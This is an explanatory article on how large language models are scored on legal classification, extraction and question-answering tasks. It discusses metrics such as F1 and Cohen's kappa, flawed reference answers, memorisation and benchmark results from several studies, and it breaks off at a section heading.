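# How reliable large language models are on legal text tasks, and how to check their outputs against expert lawyers

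## The four tasks and how an answer is marked

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. Lawyers, judges, government agencies and people without a lawyer now use LLMs to work with statutes, contracts and court decisions. To measure how reliable the outputs are, researchers give a model a set of legal texts and compare each output with a reference answer, which is the label, passage, summary or reply that a person, usually a lawyer, has supplied for the same text. The comparison produces a score, and most published claims about how well LLMs handle law are based on such scores.

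### Four tasks

Most of this work comes down to four tasks, which differ in how far a question has one right answer.

Classification means choosing a label from a fixed list. For example, a tenant writes to a legal-aid office about a deposit that the landlord has kept, and the model has to file the message under housing law rather than family or employment law. Most lawyers would pick the same label. The choice is harder when the labels are closer in meaning. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests models on how later courts treated earlier decisions. The line between "criticizing" and "questioning" a precedent depends heavily on context, so some of the answers that the paper's metric counts as incorrect may be legally defensible.

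Extraction means pulling particular items out of a document, such as the parties to a contract or the date it takes effect. A date has one right answer. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covered 140 studies of language models in law, also found a looser kind of extraction, in which the model reads court documents and identifies the relevant factors itself, and lawyers then had to refine the list.

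Summarisation has no single right answer. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a model to break Italian tax-court decisions into separate legal issues and summarise each. One decision concerned a snail farmer who bought a tractor before the farm had produced anything and wanted the value-added tax back. A hundred-word summary of that decision could be worded in many acceptable ways, but it would be wrong if it said the farmer lost.

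Question answering is the most varied of the four tasks. LaborBench, a test set that Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho introduced in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claimant in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from unemployment benefit. However, a tenant who asks what to do about an eviction notice could get several different and equally sound replies.

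Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, make a related distinction between decision tasks, where the model chooses, ranks or predicts, and generation tasks, where it writes. For decisions, researchers mostly count right and wrong answers. For written text, they use ROUGE, which counts the words an output shares with the reference, or BERTScore, which measures how similar the word representations of the two texts are, or they ask a person or another model to mark it. Question answering includes both kinds of task.

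### One output from statute to score

One LaborBench question is whether a state has a statute that allows it to deduct food stamp overpayments from a person's unemployment benefits.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put the question to a research tool called STARA. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search has fetched.) STARA splits a state's code into provisions, attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each, and uses a language model to pick out the ones that bear on the question. For West Virginia, the source text was the state's unemployment insurance code, the prompt was the question with some explanatory context, and the output was "true".

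The reference answer came from a 200-page comparison of state laws that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling each year. The attorneys did not list West Virginia, so the reference answer was "false" and the model's output counted as an error. When the researchers checked the state's code, they found that the model was right and the attorneys had missed a provision. Section 21A-6-17 authorises the commissioner to withhold unemployment compensation to recover overpaid food stamps.

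STARA also answered "true" for Michigan and received the same mark, but for the opposite reason. The Michigan section only authorises the agency to share information with the US Department of Agriculture. Telling the two answers apart requires reading the statutes.

Afane and colleagues reviewed all 181 cases in which STARA had answered "true" contrary to the reference. In 135, the attorneys had left out a real provision. Another 44 were reasoning errors, and in two the tool had cited the wrong state. Many of the 44 arose because the question did not specify whether to count a rule that remains in the code but applies only to old claims. Correcting the reference raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

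The second figure, 92%, needs some caution because some of the researchers who checked STARA's answers had helped to build it. They also checked only disagreements, so they would not have found provisions that both STARA and the Department missed. The two commercial products in the study, Westlaw AI (58% accuracy) and Lexis+ AI (64%), never got a full correction of the same kind, so their scores are not comparable with STARA's 92%. In a partial check covering three questions, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be right, which suggests that a full correction would have raised its score only a little.

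### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, works poorly when what a lawyer is looking for is rare. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, 20 of them relevant to a dispute. A model flags 25 clauses and is right about 15, so it raises 10 false alarms and misses 5 relevant clauses.

Precision is the share of the model's finds that are right: 15 / 25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the truly relevant clauses that it found: 15 / 20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

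F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The model's accuracy is 85%, because it also correctly left 70 irrelevant clauses unflagged. A model that flagged nothing would still be 80% accurate, but its recall would be zero. F1 is less misleading because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If the model flagged all 100 clauses, recall would be perfect, but precision would fall to 0.20 and F1 to 0.33.

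F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a lawyer who will read every flagged clause anyway can tolerate false alarms far more easily than missed clauses. An F1 in the 0.60s may also be respectable on one test set and, on another, lower than the score of a program that gives the same answer every time. About half of the yes-or-no questions put to STARA have "true" as their reference answer, so a program that always answers "true" gets a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. Westlaw AI scored 0.64.

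### Cohen's kappa

When two people mark the same outputs, the obvious measure is how often they agree. But two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they are reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement to expect by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. Take two reviewers who each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 84:

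| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 82 | 8 |
| First reviewer fails | 8 | 2 |

If both reviewers had passed answers at random, each with probability 0.9, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. This low figure is less surprising given the table, which shows that both reviewers failed only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them failed.

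If each reviewer had passed 50 answers, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots on Chinese civil cases, two legal experts agreed 96% of the time on one task, with a kappa of 0.92. By the formula, chance agreement on that task must have been about 50%.

In the Italian tax study, at the other extreme, two experts with doctorates in tax law rated parts of the model's output from 1 to 5, and nearly all their ratings were high. On every scale they were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time, yet on most scales kappa was close to zero or negative. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that kappa is uninformative in such conditions and prefer another chance-corrected measure, Gwet's AC2, which never fell below 0.93. That is a fair defence of the two raters, but the sample had hardly any poor answers, so no statistic computed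 from it can show whether both experts would catch the same poor answer.

### Where a score can mislead

The West Virginia case is not the only example of a wrong reference. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests systems that look for false citations in legal briefs. The researchers examined apparent false alarms and found small mistakes that were already in the original briefs, such as "Gieg v. DRR" for "Gieg v. DDR", or page 659 of volume 216 for a case in volume 276. They changed the reference labels to match.

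A reference can also be one defensible answer among several. Two Italian experts, working separately under guidelines they had written together, listed the legal issues in the same 20 judgments. One found 47 and the other 37. The model's F1 was 72.7% against the first list and 83.6% against the second. The experts' agreement with each other, also measured as F1, was 88.1%, so part of the model's shortfall on issues may reflect the room for judgment in the task. The experts agreed at 97.1% on which citations were relevant to each issue, while the model scored about 74%, a gap that is much harder to attribute to differences in judgment. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends that researchers label expert disagreement and keep it in the data. One way to do so is to report two scores. Across all 50 judgments in the Italian study, the model's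 recall was 75.5% on issues that at least one expert had listed and 84.1% on issues that both had listed.

Even with a sound reference, the metric may measure something other than legal quality. Language models write free text, so a program has to decide whether that text matches the reference before anyone can compute precision. Kelsall and colleagues cite a comparison by Hamdani and colleagues in which precision was 35% when the wording had to match exactly, 73% when known alternative names counted, and 81% when near matches did. The score also depends on the method of averaging. In the Italian study, recall against one expert was 69.9% with the issues from 35 judgments pooled together, but 86.3% when each judgment counted equally, because a few judgments with many issues lowered the pooled figure. Some issues were also missing because the prompt called for the main issues, "typically one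 or two", while the experts listed everything that met their definition.

Reviewers also make mistakes, or disagree so much that it is hard to call anything a mistake. The review by Kelsall and colleagues describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues, who asked mid-level and senior lawyers to mark conflicting clauses in contracts. Together the lawyers identified 43 conflicts, but only two participants had similar annotations. In 58% of the papers with qualitative evaluation, the people judging the outputs included the papers' own authors. A model that marks another model's output can make different mistakes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on questions about Korean statutes, the model grader tended to mark down answers that were more specific than a terse official reply. It also passed generic answers that human reviewers had faulted for omitting details such as the ministry responsible.

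### Stakes and difficulty

How likely these failures are depends on the task. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, argue that evaluation is weakest for the tasks where a capable model would change legal work most. They sort legal uses of AI into information processing, such as summarising or labelling by area of law; work that needs creativity, reasoning or judgment, such as drafting a court filing; and prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. For each, they ask whether there is a clear correct answer and whether the information that determines it is available to the system.

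Information processing tasks mostly have a clear correct answer, and the data mostly contains what is needed to reach it. A court filing has no single correct answer, since reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. For prediction, the data leaves out relevant facts such as the defendant's intentions or the habits of a particular judge. Reliable drafting of filings would change the profession a great deal, far more than sorting requests by area of law, but there is less evidence that models can do it because drafts are harder to mark.

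People then fill the gap with whatever is easy to score. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, but the model may have seen similar questions in training, and the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subject matter, which is what language models are best at. Research on predicting court decisions has had worse problems. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, which found that only 12 did. Most of the others had given the system the text of the judgment, including the verdict.

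Models have improved enormously since early 2024, but the argument still holds because it concerns how anyone would know that a model can do the work. It needs two qualifications. First, "stakes" here means the effect on the legal profession, which is different from the harm to a client. Translation counts as information processing, yet Kapoor and colleagues note that a translation error can cause an asylum claim to fail. Second, the reference answer can be wrong even when a question has a clear answer. The STARA study used only the yes-or-no questions in LaborBench, about as favourable a case as law offers, and the 135 omissions still amount to 8% of those 1,647 questions.

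Later reviews suggest that researchers have mostly kept to tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Of the 140 studies that Kelsall and colleagues examined, 81% used quantitative metrics, most often F1, and only 21% combined them with qualitative assessment. Nearly all studies of judgment prediction treated it as classification, typically guilty or not guilty, and few studies of any kind allowed the label "unclear". Kelsall and colleagues think researchers recast legal work as labelling because F1 suits labels. That is plausible, though the low cost of labels would explain the pattern equally well.

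Their search ended in February 2025, and practice has changed since. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a shift from testing whether models recover preset answers to having experts assess open-ended legal work. However, many of the new test sets belong to companies and are not fully public, so outsiders cannot check them. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) also reports a move from single answers to work in several steps.

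Hu and colleagues want evaluation to cover a model's answer, how the model reached it, and the constraints under which it holds. A model can arrive at the right outcome through an invalid argument, or suggest a different sentence when only the defendant's sex has changed. They consider word overlap and model graders inadequate for written work and call for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that experts write for a particular task. They concede that hand-written rubrics are hard to extend to large datasets.

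The input needs checking as carefully as the output. Lou and Shin (2026) observe in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal experts have usually already removed irrelevant detail from benchmark questions and stated the facts in order. Scores on such questions are therefore an upper bound on how well a model will answer people without a lawyer, who may bury the decisive fact or leave it out.

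Sample size gets less attention than any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from all fields, found that statistical testing was rare. The Italian study is an exception. With 20 judgments, the 95% confidence interval around the F1 of 72.7% runs from 56.4% to 91.2%, so a ten-point difference between two models on a sample of that size could easily be due to chance.

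## Sorting legal text into categories

To sort legal text, a model needs a list of categories and a description of each. Projects that employ people to label documents already have these descriptions in their annotation guidelines, along with borderline examples and rules for choosing between similar labels. Researchers can put the same guidelines into a model's prompt, followed by the sentence, clause or judgment to classify and the required reply format, such as the word "Label" and then one category. A short program extracts the label from the reply and compares it with the reference answer.

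A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and definitions. A few-shot prompt adds labelled examples. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes out its reasons before it chooses a category. In fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on texts that people have labelled, so that it learns the categories. This can make a small, cheap model good at one task, but someone has to label hundreds or thousands of texts first.

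Errors can arise when a program extracts the label from a model's reply. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) had models sort sentences from Texas criminal cases into six categories, such as facts, rules and analysis. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41% under every style of prompt, well below chance. The category "Others" contained 35 of the 647 test sentences, also 5.41%, so the program extracting the labels seems to have failed to read the model's replies and assigned them all to "Others".

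### Micro-averaged and macro-averaged F1

A task with several labels has an F1 for each, and researchers have to combine them into one figure. Suppose a legal-aid office receives 100 messages, and a model files them like this:

| Category | Messages | Filed correctly | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 80 | 76 | 6 | 4 | 0.938 |
| Family | 15 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.645 |
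| Employment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.286 |

Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the three categories' F1 scores, (0.938 + 0.645 + 0.286) / 3 = 0.623. A category with few messages counts as much as one with many.

Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts from all categories before calculating the score. Here, 87 correct answers, 13 false alarms and 13 misses give 2 × 87 / (2 × 87 + 13 + 13) = 0.87. When every text gets exactly one label, each mistake is a false alarm for one category and a miss for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy.

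Suppose the model stops using the employment label and files those two messages under housing. An office with a single employment lawyer would notice the change, but micro F1 falls only from 0.87 to 0.86, while macro F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.52.

Many papers instead report a weighted F1, in which each category counts in proportion to its size. It behaves much like the micro average. In the LAMUS study, a fine-tuned model called LegalBERT had a weighted F1 of 0.81 on the Texas sentences, 62% of which were facts. Its macro F1, which counts all six categories equally, was about 0.67. The model did worst on statements of legal rules, finding only 32% of them, and these would matter most to anyone collecting rules from case law. But rare categories make macro F1 unstable. The test set had only 27 sentences stating an issue, so a few lucky guesses would change the average.

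Some studies calculate macro F1 differently. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) labelled types of argument in Czech supreme court decisions. A paragraph could have several labels or none. For each label, they averaged the F1 for detecting its presence and the F1 for detecting its absence. They wanted to count arguments across some 300,000 decisions, and a model that overused a label would distort the counts. Their best result for argument types was 77.5%. This figure is not comparable with an ordinary macro F1, because a model that never used a rare label would still score nearly 50% for it on this measure.

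### GPT-4 with the law students' guidelines

Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, nearly the same guidelines that law students had used. The task comes from statutory interpretation. A lawyer arguing about the meaning of a phrase in a statute, such as "digital musical recording", looks for sentences in earlier decisions that help to explain it. The students had sorted such sentences into four groups:

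- high value, if the sentence explicitly explains the phrase
- certain value, if it supports some conclusion about the meaning
- potential value, if it only adds a little information
- no value, if it adds nothing to the statute

The researchers removed instructions about the students' spreadsheet, replaced "students" with "system", turned a flow chart into a list of questions and left out several examples to save space. The resulting prompt was several pages long. They then submitted 256 sentences on five phrases, one sentence at a time.

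GPT-4 scored poorly, with an F1 of 0.53 and an accuracy of 46%. The reported recall equals the accuracy in every run, as it would if the scores were weighted by category size. The correct label was "potential value" for 160 of the 256 sentences, so a program that always chose that label would have an accuracy of 62.5% and a weighted F1 of 0.48.

GPT-4 looked better when compared with people. Savelka and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can also handle more than two annotators and give part credit for near misses. The reference answers were consensus labels from two legal scholars, who made a second pass after the students. GPT-4's alpha against them was 0.51, which presumably includes part credit, since an alpha this high is otherwise hard to reconcile with 46% exact matches. The eleven students ranged from about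 0.1 to 0.6, with a stronger group above 0.5 and a weaker one below 0.4. GPT-4 was about as good as the stronger students, but well below the 0.79 agreement between the two scholars.

GPT-4's mistakes also exposed a weak definition in the guidelines. The model labeled too many sentences "certain value", and its explanations showed that the guidelines allowed this label for even vague conclusions about a phrase. The researchers narrowed the definition to sentences that explain the phrase implicitly. F1 rose to 0.57 and accuracy to 55%, although the model then used the label too rarely. The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers found the problem and measured the improvement on the same 256 sentences.

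Prompt changes unrelated to the definitions also affected the labels. Sending several dozen sentences together instead of one at a time lowered F1 only from 0.53 to 0.52, but GPT-4 labeled many sentences differently, and the alpha between the two sets of labels was just 0.58. When the researchers also asked for a shorthand explanation of each label in the batch, F1 fell to 0.37, and agreement with the one-at-a-time labels fell to 0.36. Because F1 can stay nearly the same while many labels change, anyone planning to use such labels should run the same texts through two prompt layouts and compare the results.

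### Types of judicial reasoning

Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) tried a harder distinction in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, using paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. "Formal" reasoning applies a rule more or less mechanically and excludes social and economic considerations. "Grand" reasoning treats law as something judges keep improving, taking consequences into account. The third label, "none", covers everything else, such as procedure.

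Four upper-year law students worked on the guidelines for a semester, meeting weekly to discuss disagreements. Their agreement improved after they received a decision chart, but only to an alpha of 0.63. They labelled 2,748 paragraphs, of which just 329 were formal.

The researchers put the students' definitions, examples or decision steps into prompts for GPT-4. They also fine-tuned several smaller models on three-quarters of the labelled paragraphs and tested them on the rest. The best of these was LEGAL-BERT, which had already been trained on legal texts, including Supreme Court cases. The table gives F1 by category.

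| Model and method | Grand | Formal | None | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGAL-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, examples | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, decision steps | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The last column is the unweighted mean of the other three. The paper reports lower macro scores for GPT-4 (0.22, 0.45 and 0.34) than its own category scores produce. A few replies that matched none of the categories could have caused this if they were counted as extra categories with an F1 of zero. A gap of about 0.2 between GPT-4 and LEGAL-BERT is a safer estimate than the 0.48 given in the paper's text.

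GPT-4's main error was labeling too many paragraphs as formal reasoning. When given the definitions, it found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it labeled formal actually were. A historian who used those labels to track formalism over time would be counting mostly misclassified paragraphs.

The results of Savelka and Thalken conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4 had middling scores in both studies, but Savelka and colleagues compared it with students, while Thalken and colleagues compared it with a model trained on about 2,000 labelled paragraphs. Thalken and colleagues also took their prompts directly from the students' guidelines, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

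### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The nearest recent evidence is Ringe (2026), *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, which tested four 2026 models (Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, MiniMax M3 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4) on decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. German lawyers traditionally distinguish four ways to interpret a statute: by its wording, by its place in the wider system of rules, by the legislature's intentions and by its purpose. The models had to decide whether a sentence supported a particular reading of a provision and, if so, in which of these ways.

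Without fine-tuning, the models' average F1 over seven yes-or-no tasks was between 70.4 and 79.2 out of 100. Arguments from wording were the easiest to identify, at 82.9, and arguments from the system of rules were the hardest, at 58.4. The latter were hard because they can look like arguments from wording. In one of Ringe's examples, a court uses section 46 of the electoral act to explain section 37, which is an argument from the system, but the sentence resembles an argument from wording because it quotes the word "redetermination" from section 46. The models tended to rely on surface cues, such as the German word for "wording" or the citation of a second provision.

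These scores look much better than GPT-4's in 2023, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A quarter of Ringe's test items were positive, far more than in real decisions. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.70 on such a set wrongly flags 10% of the negative items. If only one item in twenty were positive, the same classifier's precision would be about 0.27. Only one person, a doctoral student in law, annotated the items, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. Ringe did not test the most capable closed models or compare any model with a fine-tuned one.

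LAMUS includes that comparison, though with small models. Llama 3 8B, a general model that anyone can download, was 75.9% accurate on the Texas sentences with a chain-of-thought prompt. Fine-tuned on 2,585 labelled sentences, it reached 85.3% in the best of 36 training set-ups, and 80.4% in an earlier one. LegalBERT, which is about seventy times smaller, reached 81.3%. So fine-tuning still improved accuracy, at least for models of this size.

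The same experiments give reason to doubt general rules about prompts. Asking for reasons raised Llama 3 8B's score by ten points but had not helped GPT-4 in the Savelka study. Labelled examples slightly improved GPT-4's results on judicial reasoning, but a hundred of them cut Llama's accuracy from 67% to 54%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their examples were too generic for the language of Texas criminal courts.

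Prompting alone probably works much better now than it did in 2023. But none of these studies compares a leading 2026 model with a fine-tuned one on a distinction as hard as formal versus grand reasoning, so it is still unknown whether prompting has caught up with fine-tuning.

Some of this gap may never close, because the labels themselves are unreliable. In the Czech study, annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a paragraph relied on case law (alpha of about 0.95). For arguments from practical consequences, alpha was only about 0.2, even after months of work on the guidelines. Koref and colleagues found that most of these disagreements were reasonable and attribute them to the legal concepts. An arbiter settled each dispute, so every paragraph has a reference answer, but this doesn't make the concepts any clearer.

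### Memorisation of public cases

Language models are trained on many public court decisions, which can inflate their test scores. If the training data included a decision together with its label, for example in a public database, the model may recall the answer without working it out. If the data included the decision and commentary on it, the model may recall what the case is about from its name. In both situations, the score will overstate how well the model handles new rulings. Training on the text alone is a smaller problem when the labels are new, as the formal and grand labels were in 2023.

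Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, had models sort 8,419 decisions from the Supreme Court Database into 15 broad topics and then into 279 narrow ones. The database's topic labels are public, so the models may have seen them in training. On the broad topics, a DeepSeek model had an F1 of 0.82, against 0.79 for Legal-BERT. On the narrow topics, both scored about 0.60.

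Despite its title, the study does not test for memorisation. The researchers did not check whether scores fall when case names change, or whether they are lower for decisions issued after a model was trained. The study's discussion of memory is largely about how much text a model can take in at once. This difference in capacity may well explain DeepSeek's small lead, since it received up to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each opinion, whereas Legal-BERT handles 512 at a time. The results also do not show that prompting has caught up with fine-tuning, because the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek as well. The printed prompt for the broad topics contains a numbering error, since its list of topics stops at 12 but one of the worked examples has the answer 13.

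A more direct test is to disguise the cases. Arvin (2025) did this in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, using CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a passage from a US opinion that cites another case, and the model must choose which of five short statements describes what the cited court held. Arvin had a model replace the case names and citations with invented ones and leave the legal reasoning unchanged. GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

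So GPT-4o did not depend much on names and citations. It could still have recognised the passages, because only about 10% of the text in a typical question had changed and the five answer choices were the same. Arvin accepts that the test is not conclusive.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) concluded that memorisation accounts for part of models' scores on SARA, a public set of US tax-law questions. Models saw an original test item among three reworded versions, with "none of the above" as a fifth option, and had to pick the one that came from the dataset. A model that has never seen the dataset should do no better than chance, after correcting for its preference for certain answer positions.

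They also changed the amounts in the cases and in the tax rules, and worked out the new answers with a logic program. Models that answered directly were unstable under these changes. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the quiz, since a model may misapply an altered rule because it has learned the real one, and having learned the real tax code is useful in practice. The cleanest check for classifying judgments is to test the model on decisions published after its training data ends, ideally with labels that nobody has put online.

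### Verifying the labels in LAMUS

LAMUS is mainly a dataset of 2.9 million labelled sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. That was too many for people to label, so Wang and colleagues used the model Llama 3 70B. They checked the labels at two points, and the error rates they report need careful reading.

GPT-4 received 4,042 Texas sentences with their human labels and had to classify each label as right or wrong. It flagged 1,058 as wrong. Reviewers reread those sentences in context and found that 273 of the labels were wrong, which is 26% of those GPT-4 flagged and 6.8% of the total.

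The paper nevertheless estimates that 785 labels, or 19.4%, were wrong, and its abstract mentions correcting nearly 20% of annotation errors. The paper describes the 785 as the confirmed errors plus others found in spot checks. But 785 is also exactly the number of objections that the reviewers rejected (1,058 minus 273). The most likely explanation is that the paper mistakenly counted correct labels as errors. The 6.8% figure is safer, but it is a minimum because the reviewers only spot-checked the sentences that GPT-4 had accepted.

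Two experts independently labelled 600 of the Supreme Court sentences, 100 from each category. They gave the same label 87.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The model's labels matched one expert's in 90.5% of cases and the other's in 87.8%, so the model agreed with each expert about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

That is a good result, but the error rate for the whole corpus may differ from 11%, because the sample gave all six categories equal weight, whereas rules and analysis each make up more than a quarter of the corpus and issues are rare. Estimating the overall rate would require weighting the disagreement in each category by that category's true share. Even if the overall rate is near 11%, an expert would dispute the labels of more than 300,000 sentences. A researcher studying one of the rarer categories should check a fresh sample of it first.

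### LegalBench

The best-known collection of short legal tasks is LegalBench, a large open-source set with many contributors. On 13 October 2026, the *LegalBench* page of Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56% accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon 88.30%. GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to the GPT-4 of the 2023 studies, scored 80.46% on the same page.

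The top scores have risen slowly. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 87.03%, and eighteen models now score between 86% and 89%. Differences of a few hundredths of a point don't matter in practice. Because the questions are public, some of the answers may be in the models' training data.

The tasks fall into six groups: spotting issues, recalling rules, predicting an outcome under a rule, analysing how a rule applies, interpreting text and recognising an argument's function. Many are classification tasks, and some require a short free-text answer. Vals AI shows one question that asks where the US rules of civil procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Models got no credit for citing Rule 5, which covers notice later in the case. A lawyer would probably have asked which kind of notice was meant.

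A test of this kind leaves out most of the legal work that surrounds a classification. Someone has already chosen the passage and decided which question to ask about it. The model does not have to find the relevant paragraph in a 60-page judgment, notice that a later case has overruled it, or tell a client that there are too few facts to give an answer. The single average also does not show which tasks a model is bad at. Scores are far lower when the model has to find the law itself. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, the best system's score was 55.77% on 5 November 2026.

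## Extracting facts, clauses and rules

Extraction tests give the model a whole contract, judgment or statute book, rather than the preselected text used in classification tests. The model has to find particular items, such as the governing law, the sum awarded or the provision that lets an agency recover a debt. It can miss an item, return something that does not belong, or return the right item with the wrong content. Marking rules penalise these errors so differently that the same output can score very well under one rule and poorly under another.

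### How extraction is scored

Suppose a contract contains this clause: "The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the fees paid in the preceding twelve months, except for breach of confidentiality." A lawyer has marked all 23 words as the reference answer. A model returns only the first 18, leaving out the exception.

Under exact match, the model scores zero. Another method counts the words that the two spans (continuous stretches of text) have in common. All 18 of the model's words are in the reference, so precision is 1.00, recall is 18 / 23 = 0.78 and F1 is 0.88. Under a looser rule that accepts any overlap, the model gets full marks. Yet advice based on this extract would be badly wrong for a client whose trade secrets the supplier had leaked. Exact match penalises this error, but it would also give zero to a model that only left off the full stop.

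Many studies therefore use a different rule for each type of field. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had six models extract 26 fields from 24 public US contracts. Names of contracts and choices from a fixed list had to match exactly. A date, duration or sum of money counted as correct if the model's answer contained the reference answer, or if its supporting quote overlapped with the lawyers' passage. For whole clauses, overlap was enough. The paper gives no minimum overlap, and without one a model could pass by returning the entire page around an indemnity clause.

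The scoring program did not convert dates or currencies to a common format, so "3 June 2024" would not match "June 3, 2024" unless the quoted passages overlapped. No model had an F1 above 0.74 for the date of signature or above 0.48 for annual contract value. Lincoln and colleagues think the matching rules and field definitions explain much of the models' weakness on such fields.

Field-by-field accuracy is simpler. Each field is right or wrong, and the score is the share that are right. This works well for a database with one value per cell but less well for lists, because a model that finds nine of the ten statutes cited in a judgment gets the same mark as one that finds none.

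If a contract has no renewal clause, the right answer is "none". Accuracy counts that answer as correct, so a model that returns very little can score well on documents with many empty fields. F1 excludes correct "none" answers because nothing was found or missed, but an invented renewal clause lowers precision.

The 24 contracts had 624 fields in total, and the lawyers made 508 annotations, so at least 116 fields were empty. The share of empty fields is probably larger in an ordinary set of contracts, because the researchers used only contracts in which a first machine pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields. That selection gave the models fewer chances to invent content for empty fields.

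### Lenient and strict marking

Two older studies show how much a score can depend on the marking rule. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*, Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024) tested GPT-4 on 260 judgments from UK employment tribunals. It had to extract eight items from each judgment, including the facts, the claims, the statutes and precedents cited, the outcome and the reasons. A legal expert had no reference answers written in advance, but compared each output with the judgment and marked each item 1 or 0. A law professor supervised and made random checks.

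GPT-4 scored 100% on both statutes and precedents, 99.6% on reasons, 98.1% on claims and 94.2% on facts. Its lowest score was 91.2%, for assigning the outcome one of four labels.

These figures are less impressive because 163 of the 260 judgments were only one page long. Where a judgment cited no precedents, GPT-4 only had to report that there were none. Only 124 judgments contained enough about the facts, claims and outcome to be useful for training a program to predict results. GPT-4 made about ten errors on facts in those, against about five in the other 136, so its error rate was roughly twice as high when there was more to extract.

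The weakest score probably understates what GPT-4 could do. Of the about 23 wrong labels, 16 were withdrawn claims that GPT-4 had labelled "other" instead of "claimant loses". Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues describe this as inconsistency rather than inaccuracy, since GPT-4 had labelled most withdrawn claims "claimant loses". A more serious failure, which rewording the prompt did not fix, occurred in a case with 14 claimants. GPT-4 gave the outcome for two and added that the others could be "similarly organised".

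A Chinese test from September 2024 was much stricter. Ten law graduates annotated 215 cases, and the researchers compared the outputs of 13 models with these annotations. In one task, the models had to list every personal name, verb, place, number, legal term and so on. GPT-4o did best, with an average F1 of 0.65, and most models scored below 0.30 on legal terms. GPT-4o also did best at listing the events of a case, with an F1 of 0.52.

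GPT-4o was a newer model than GPT-4, so the lower scores are unlikely to mean that models had become worse at reading judgments. The Chinese test marked an event wrong if its wording differed from the reference by more than 15%. If the difference is counted in words, changing one word of a six-word event exceeds that limit. "A borrowed 5,000 yuan from B" and "B lent A 5,000 yuan" describe the same loan, but the test would not count them as a match. The researchers attribute the low scores on legal terms to a lack of legal knowledge, though it is also hard to decide whether a word like "contract" is a legal term or a common noun.

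In the same test, models had to name the statutory articles that applied to a set of facts. The best F1 score was 0.36, compared with GPT-4's 100% for extracting citations from the tribunal judgments. The marking rule explains only part of this gap. Choosing the right article from the facts also requires knowing the law, whereas a citation can be copied from the judgment.

### The cost of a miss and of a false find

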